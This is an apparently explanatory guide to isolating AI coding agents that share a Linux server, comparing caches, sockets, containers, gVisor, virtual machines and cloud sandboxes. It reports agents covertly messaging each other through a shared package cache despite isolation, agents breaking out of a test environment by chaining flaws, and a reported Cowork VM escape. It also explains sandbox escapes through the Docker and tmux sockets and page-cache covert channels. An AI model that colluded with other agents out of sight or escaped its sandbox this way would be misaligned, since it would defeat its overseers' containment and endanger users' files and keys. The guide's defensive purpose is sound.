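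Package caches connect unrelated projects. Hartherz's settings let sandboxed commands write to the store of pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, because Claude Code couldn't otherwise install packages. Pnpm keeps one copy of each package for all of a user's projects, so the store carries the same risk as the shared ~/.cache in Apache Magpie's example. Package managers can catch some tampering by comparing files with recorded checksums, but this doesn't help if the program that does the checking is in a writable folder. Alice can give each session its own cache, though each session then has to download everything again, or she can fill a shared cache herself and give agents read-only access.

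Databases are harder to separate with path grants, because programs usually reach them through a network port. If the tests of both A1 and A2 use a database called billing_test, one run may delete tables while the other is reading them. The simplest fix is to put the session's name in the database's name. Each session can also start its own database server and keep the server's files in the session directory. In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, each command has its own localhost, the address a computer uses for itself, so two servers can use the same port. For the same reason, a command can't reach a server that an earlier command started, so A1 has to start the database and run the tests in one command.

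### Sockets

File rules limit what a command can open, but a command that connects to a socket can have another program act for it. Docker's socket, usually /var/run/docker.sock, is the most dangerous common example. The service behind it normally runs as root and will start a container with any part of the host's disk mounted inside, so access to the socket can give an ordinary user, or A1, a root shell on the host.

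A read-only mount of the Docker socket stops a process from changing the file's entry on the disk, but the process can still connect and send requests. On most systems, the socket's permission bits let only root and members of the docker group connect, but a developer who uses Docker daily is normally in that group, and so are her agents.

Less powerful sockets can also let a command get around the sandbox. ssh-agent signs logins with Alice's keys, so A1 could use its socket to log in to her other machines without reading a key. Tmux, which keeps terminal sessions running in the background, puts its socket under /tmp by default and accepts commands to type text into those terminals, which run outside the sandbox. Access to all of /tmp can therefore give A1 control of a terminal as well as files, unless the sandbox also blocks sockets. A private /tmp also hides the tmux socket from A1.

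The `/sandbox` panel in Claude Code shows whether the optional socket filter for Linux is missing. A Codex permission profile can list the sockets that commands may use and block others by path. OpenAI describes allowing sockets as an escape hatch for tools such as Docker and advises using it sparingly.

If A1 needs Docker, Alice can use Docker's rootless mode, which runs the service under her UID instead of root's. A1 could then still reach everything she owns, but not Bob's private files or the operating system. She could also let only particular Docker commands run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic recommends narrow patterns such as `docker compose *` over `docker *`, but `docker compose` reads its configuration from a project file that A1 can edit, so Alice still has to read that file before she approves the command.

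Services that listen on a network port are also exposed. On a Mac, Claude Code has a setting that lets sandboxed commands use localhost, and it opens every port there. Anthropic gives the example of a debugger that doesn't require a password, which a sandboxed command could use to run code outside the sandbox.

### What /proc and the page cache reveal

Linux shows information about each running process in a directory under /proc. On an ordinary installation, any user can read the command that started a process, including its arguments. If A1 starts a database tool with the password as an argument, Bob can see the password while the tool runs. Normally, only root and processes with the same UID can read a process's environment variables. But A2 has the same UID as A1, so without a sandbox it can read the variables of A1's harness, which may include the key used to pay for the model.

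The session design described earlier prevents this by giving each sandbox its own /proc. An administrator can also mount the host's /proc with the `hidepid` option, which hides other users' processes. This keeps Bob out but doesn't separate A1 from A2. On a host without either protection, agents should pass passwords through a private file or a pipe, not as command-line arguments.

Linux's inotify feature can also notify a program whenever another program creates, opens or changes a file in a directory, and it requires only permission to read the directory. Bob can use it on /tmp to see the name of every file that A1 creates there, even one that exists for a fraction of a second. With read-only access to A1's project folder, A2 can see which files A1 opens and when. A per-user temporary directory stops Bob, and blocking reads between sessions stops A2.

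The page cache, where the kernel keeps recently used parts of files in memory, is a harder leak to close. All processes share it, so one process may be able to work out what another has recently opened. *Page Cache Attacks* (Gruss, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) showed that an ordinary process could monitor other processes this way, in units of 4 kilobytes, and recover automatically generated temporary passwords. The attack used mincore, a Linux system call that reported which parts of a file were in memory. In 2019 the kernel's developers restricted mincore so that it no longer reveals this about files the caller can't modify.

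That blocked one method, but others remained. Linux later gained a similar call, cachestat, which the developers restricted in February 2025 after Neela, Juffinger and colleagues in Graz reported the problem. Their paper *Eviction Notice*, presented in February 2026, describes several other methods. The simplest uses only timing. The attacker asks the kernel to drop part of a file from memory, waits, and then reads it. On the researchers' machine, the read took about 0.9 microseconds if another process had used that part in the meantime and 47 microseconds if not.

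Using this method from one container, the researchers detected all five shells they launched in a neighbouring container, because each shell loads the same system library. They also identified which of 100 popular websites a browser was opening, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of 90.5% for their best method and 88.1% for timing alone. They tested only those 100 sites, so the score would probably be lower for someone who browses freely.

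Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* that stronger isolation doesn't remove this timing signal if the storage is shared. They timed file reads across ordinary containers, containers with a separate kernel layer, and virtual machines. The signal remained wherever the observer and the target read through the same files in the host's page cache. It weakened greatly or disappeared when each had its own disk device, or when the virtual machine's disk bypassed that cache. In one test, they monitored a WordPress site's database from outside and could tell some user and administrator actions apart.

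For Alice, this is a small risk compared with an open home directory. An attacker can only time files it can read, and if A2 can read A1's private files, it doesn't need timing. Timing can still reveal activity in files that everyone can read, such as system libraries, which might show that A1 has started a compiler or a shell. Neela and colleagues suggest restricting the request that drops a file from memory, which they expect would stop their fastest attacks, but they consider the general problem open. A server with hostile users who care about each other's activity should give each of them separate storage.

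### Disk space

One session can stop all the others by filling the disk, usually by accident. In *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache*, a user describes shell commands that failed with the message "Disk quota exceeded". The code editor Cursor's cache had taken 2.9 of the 3.6 gigabytes in an in-memory /tmp, almost exactly the 80% that systemd allows each user by default. The quota probably left room for other users, but this user's own programs could no longer write to /tmp.

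Other users report much larger amounts. *Devcontainer /tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers* describes the same kind of cache building up inside development containers and surviving restarts, because those containers kept /tmp on disk. The harness's own files can also grow. *Claude Desktop* reports 472 gigabytes of debugging data in a hidden folder, and *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open* attributes the lost space to a log database. These individual complaints show that such growth happens, but not how common it is.

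A filesystem quota limits how much data can be stored. The usual kind counts everything owned by one UID and blocks further writes once the total reaches a fixed maximum. Administrators can also set a lower limit that a user may exceed for a short time, such as a week. On Alice and Bob's server, quotas would keep Alice's agents from using up Bob's space. But like systemd's limit on /tmp, they apply per user, not per session.

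To limit each session separately, Alice has a few options:

- Some Linux filesystems, including ext4 and XFS, support project quotas, which count the files under one directory. An administrator can set one on each session directory, but a harness without administrator rights can't.
- An in-memory /tmp can have a maximum size, which suits harnesses that keep one sandbox for the whole session.
- The shell command `ulimit -f` sets the largest file that a process and its children may write. It needs no special rights and would stop a single runaway log, but not a command that writes thousands of small files.

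None of these covers the logs that a harness writes outside the session directory, unless the whole harness runs under the same limit. Alice therefore needs a quota for her whole account, or at least needs to check the hidden folders in her home directory regularly. NVIDIA recommends regularly clearing out or replacing sandboxes, partly because old ones also accumulate code and secrets.

### Shared storage as a message channel

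Two agents can exchange messages anywhere they can both write. They can also do so if each session can write only to its own directory but can read the others, because A1 can leave a note in its directory and A2 can reply in its own. Alice might want this when A1 and A2 are working on parts of one job. But it is a problem if A2 has read an injected instruction, because A2 can then write it where A1 will find it, and A1 may trust a file from a fellow agent more than a web page.

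Agents can communicate through shared storage that was meant for something else. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages by creating directories in the cache of a shared package repository, using only the access they needed to install packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Directory names can carry text, so agents could still communicate under a rule that let them create empty directories but not files.

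Alice can find the channels on her own machine by listing every place that one session can change and another can observe. These usually include the project's .git directory, the package caches, any shared database and the real /tmp. She can then remove write access where sessions don't need it, and send the exchanges she wants through an exchange directory like the one in the session design.

Agents that deliberately cooperate will still be able to communicate through some channels. Neela and colleagues sent 37.7 kilobytes per second between two processes through the page cache alone, using the system call that Linux restricted in 2025. Even a slower method could send a password or a short instruction in a moment. Closing these channels matters only if Alice expects two of her agents to hide their communication from her, and she would need to give them separate storage to do it.

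## Containers, virtual machines and the shared kernel

Permission bits, mount namespaces and Landlock rules all rely on the same kernel for enforcement. The kernel stores each process's UID, view of the directory tree and any restrictions in its own memory. Ordinary programs can't write to that memory, but they can make requests to the kernel, and a flaw in the code that handles a request may let a program change data it shouldn't. If A2 could change its own record, it could make itself root and drop its restrictions. It could then open A1's session directory, Alice's login keys and Bob's files, however carefully Alice had written her path grants.

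Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from Sandlock's threat model for this reason. To protect against them, Alice can reduce the amount of kernel code that an agent's commands can reach, or give the agent a different kernel. Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents a new operating system for cloud providers, includes measurements of several existing options. The test started a small web server 1,000 times in each and timed how long it took to answer its first request:

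| How the server ran | Median | Slowest 1% took at least |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | 3 ms | 19 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms |
| Firecracker virtual machine | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a saved snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms |

### A user ID for each agent

The simplest change is to run each of Alice's agents under its own account. An administrator creates two accounts, say with UIDs 2001 and 2002, so that permission bits can separate A1 from A2. Defences that compare UIDs, such as the sticky bit and the symlink rule, then also work between her agents. If all four sessions on the server have their own UIDs and directories with mode 0700, no session can read or alter another's files, even without a sandbox. Separate accounts do not protect against kernel flaws. NVIDIA recommends running agent tools as their own user where possible.

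A process under another UID starts about as fast as any other and needs no extra memory, but this approach is less convenient. A harness running as Alice needs a privileged program to switch to another UID, and an administrator has to set that up. A1 also needs to reach Alice's billing project, but it can't pass through her home directory if that directory has mode 0700. She could move the project to a directory such as /srv/billing and share it through a group. The files A1 creates there would belong to A1's account, and under the common umask of 022 Alice couldn't edit them.

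The agents still share the real /tmp and the kernel.

### Containers

A container combines a mount namespace with its own process list and, usually, its own network. It starts from an image, a packaged directory tree that contains the tools a job needs. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example of a restricted container for an agent:

- The root filesystem is read-only.
- /tmp is in memory, holds at most 100 megabytes and disappears when the container stops.
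- The only way out to the network is a socket that leads to a proxy on the host.
- The container can use 2 gigabytes of memory and run 100 processes.
- A seccomp filter blocks some system calls. Docker's standard filter blocks about 44, and a custom one can block more.

The filter helps against kernel flaws because A1 can't exploit code it can't call. The example also forbids running programs from /tmp, which breaks test tools that compile and run programs there. A large build would soon fill 100 megabytes.

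The example runs the agent as UID 1000. Unless an administrator has set Docker to translate UIDs, the host's kernel uses the same number, so agents in two such containers share a UID even though each container has its own view of the system. If both containers mount the same host folder, permission bits don't protect one agent's files there from the other. Alice's UID is 1001, so she would also have to change the UID in the example before A1 could write to her project.

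*Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed runc, the low-level program that creates containers, at 52 to 65 milliseconds. Docker does more work, and Wang and Zheng put its start-up at roughly 300 milliseconds. A harness that started a new Docker container for each command would add about 9 seconds of waiting per minute at 30 commands a minute. If it kept one container for the session, Alice would wait once, but files in /tmp would also remain from one command to the next.

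Fetching software can take far longer than creating the container. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three Python packages for data analysis and machine learning, using an image that the machine hadn't stored. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Building the right image ahead of time is difficult, because the agent imported new packages after its first turn in 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they examined.

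The system uses a small set of snapshots, which are saved copies of a sandbox's memory with common packages already loaded. Restoring a snapshot took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte in the paper's tests, so a 100-megabyte snapshot would take about 0.63 seconds. The system builds its snapshots in advance and destroys each container after use, so a new container doesn't inherit files from another user's session.

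Containers share the host's kernel. Those started from the same image also share its files in the page cache, which makes the timing attacks described earlier possible. Anthropic rates the strength of a container's isolation as "setup dependent". For example, a container with Docker's socket inside it offers little protection to the host.

### gVisor

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel layer between a container and the host. When a program in the container makes a system call, a process called the Sentry intercepts it and carries out most of the work itself. A separate process, the Gofer, opens files on its behalf. An attacker would first have to find a flaw in gVisor and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. The Sentry is written mostly in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws.

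The slowdown depends heavily on the kind of work. According to Anthropic, pure calculation runs at nearly full speed and simple system calls take about twice as long, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare, reports much smaller slowdowns: 2 to 5 milliseconds more for each new network connection, and 20 to 40% more time for reading files from start to finish. Those agents mostly waited for a model to answer, which took between 500 and 3,000 milliseconds. Compilers and package managers open thousands of small files, so Anthropic's higher figures are a better guide for A1. Some programs may not run, because gVisor doesn't implement every Linux system call.

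gVisor shields the host's kernel but still depends on it. It also doesn't necessarily make private copies of the host's files, so the page-cache timing that Abudraham and colleagues measured still works.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, called the guest, with its own kernel. If A2 exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it controls only that virtual machine. To reach the host, it also needs a flaw in the program that runs the virtual machine, or in the host kernel's support for it. Firecracker, the program Amazon uses to run virtual machines for its Lambda service, stays small by emulating only a few devices.

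Anthropic says that Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. The *Nanvix* measurement of 1,055 milliseconds is much higher partly because it includes network setup and the wait for the server's first answer. Restoring a snapshot took only 69 milliseconds, so start-up time is a weak reason to avoid virtual machines if a harness keeps snapshots ready. The 5 megabytes don't include the memory the guest uses, but a coding agent needs far more for its own work. Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* recommends 1 gigabyte of memory, 5 gigabytes of disk and one processor for each agent.

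*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs each agent job in its own Firecracker virtual machine. According to the paper, this is the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to use for each job. If Alice instead put both her agents in one virtual machine, the machine would protect Bob from them, but A1 and A2 would again share a kernel.

Inconvenience may be the greater drawback. For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, and 35 had never used one. Among the 33 who had, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 complained of having to set everything up again, and 7 found sharing files with the host hard or slow. Prasakis recruited people through his own contacts and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use may well be lower among ordinary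 developers.

Prasakis also tested five virtual-machine sandboxes for Macs, one of them his own. None notified programs inside the sandbox when a file changed on the host, so a tool running there that rebuilds the project whenever Alice saves a file might miss her edits. Docker Sandboxes, one of the five, gives each virtual machine its own Docker service, so an agent can use Docker without access to the host's. This is a strong reason to choose a virtual machine even if Alice isn't worried about kernel flaws.

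Virtual machines with separate kernels can still share storage. Two of them may start from the same disk file on the host. QEMU, a common program for running virtual machines, reads such files through the host's page cache by default, but an administrator can turn off this caching for each disk.

### Sharing folders with a virtual machine

An agent in a virtual machine still has to edit the user's project, and most products mount the project folder inside the guest. The agent can then read, change or delete anything in that folder, or leave a script there that Alice later runs on the host.

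A virtual machine protects the host's files less if the host shares more than the project with it. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported on a weakness that the security company Accomplish AI had found in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work and other tasks. On a Mac, Cowork ran its commands in a Linux virtual machine, with a separate user account for each session. According to the researchers, the Mac's whole filesystem was mounted inside the virtual machine with read and write access. Only the virtual machine's root account could see this mount, but an agent that gained root access there could open any file that the Mac's user could.

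The researchers said they connected one folder to a new session, sent a short message and watched the agent read and write files all over the Mac without a permission prompt. They estimated that this affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally. These claims come from the company that found the problem.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a fix, according to The Hacker News. The next version of Cowork avoided the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported that people who still ran it locally remained exposed unless they hardened their setup. By October, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* described local sessions as an option for existing desktop installations. On the Pro and Max plans, the option covers only tasks that users started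 on their own device before 6 October 2026.

In this design, only the guest's kernel kept an agent inside the connected folder. The boundary between guest and host couldn't protect the other files, because the host had already shared them with the guest. The researchers advised sharing only the connected folders, or at least mounting the rest read-only. Sharing only those folders is much safer, because a read-only mount would still let an agent read Alice's login keys. If only those folders were shared, even an agent with root access in the guest would have no other host files to open.

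The guest's kernel also needs its own security updates. Techzine reported that Linux developers had fixed the kernel flaw behind the Cowork report in mid-June, but a virtual machine gets such a fix only when somebody updates its image.

Alice can avoid a live mount by copying or cloning the project into the virtual machine and bringing back only the changes she accepts. In *Tracekit Box*, an agent's changes return to the host one file at a time, with a decision on each. This takes more effort than a mount, but A1 can't delete Alice's only copy of the project.

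### A separate or cloud machine

An agent on a separate computer shares no kernel, page cache or disk with Alice's other programs. She can buy or rent the computer, or use a cloud service that provides a temporary machine for each task. According to Anthropic's overview, each Cowork session in the cloud gets its own sandbox, which the service creates when the session starts and destroys when it ends. All traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and any credentials in the sandbox expire within hours.

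The session can still open files on Alice's computer through Anthropic's desktop app, which limits it to the folders she has connected and checks her permissions for each request. This replaces the mount with a program that has to check paths correctly for the limit to hold. Anthropic's servers also process any files the agent opens, which may rule out the service for confidential work.

Cloud sessions are less convenient in other ways. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that the desktop app must be open for a session to reach local files, and that large files may be slower. Working files that Claude doesn't deliver are lost when the session ends. This gets rid of secrets in temporary files, but Alice could also lose a half-finished script she wanted to keep.

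Agents on separate machines can still share accounts and services. If A1 and A2 both have permission to change the same code repository, A2 can damage A1's branch from any computer. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through a package repository in July 2026 also needed only a service they could all reach.

### Choosing a level

Anthropic rates the main options in *Securely deploying AI agents*:

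| Option | Strength of isolation | Effect on speed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime (bubblewrap or Seatbelt) | Good, with secure defaults | Very low | Low |
| Container | Depends on setup | Low | Medium |
| gVisor | Excellent, if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machine | Excellent, if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

Anthropic considers the sandbox runtime a significant improvement for many individual developers. It suggests a virtual machine for organisations whose rules require a separate kernel, but warns that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, recommends isolating the sandbox's kernel from the host's more generally, using a small virtual machine, a Kata container (a container inside its own virtual machine) or a full virtual machine. It ranks this below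 its mandatory limits on writing files and network access.

The two therefore differ mainly on how many people need a separate kernel. NVIDIA's order of priorities is sensible, because an agent in a virtual machine could steal Alice's keys without exploiting any flaw if it had her home directory mounted and an open network connection.

For Alice and Bob's server, the choice depends on what might go wrong:

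| Threat | Isolation that addresses it |
|---|---|
| A1 and A2 overwrite each other's temporary files by accident | A directory for each session |
| A web page persuades A2 to read Alice's keys or change A1's files | A sandbox that limits reading and writing, or a UID for each agent with private directories |
| An agent works unattended, without permission prompts | The whole harness inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine |
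| An agent needs Docker or root access | A virtual machine with its own Docker service |
| An agent runs code that may attack the kernel | gVisor or a virtual machine for each session |
| Hostile users want to observe each other's activity | Separate machines, or virtual machines with separate storage |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* supports the row on unattended work. It says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended runs because it limits only shell commands.

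How much Alice should worry about attacks on the kernel depends partly on how capable her agents are. It used to be reasonable to assume that such an attack needed a skilled person. But Accomplish AI says that Cowork's agent got out of its virtual machine after one short message, and Prasakis points to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 by finding and combining several flaws. These cases show that agents can break out under some conditions, not that a web page could easily make A2 do it. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected mostly describe simpler failures.

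Alice can choose a different level of isolation for each agent. A2 reads strangers' web pages and needs few of her files, so she could run it in a virtual machine with no host folder mounted and copy its summaries out. A1 works closely with her code, so she could give it its own session directory and run it in a sandbox on the host, where it could use her existing tools.
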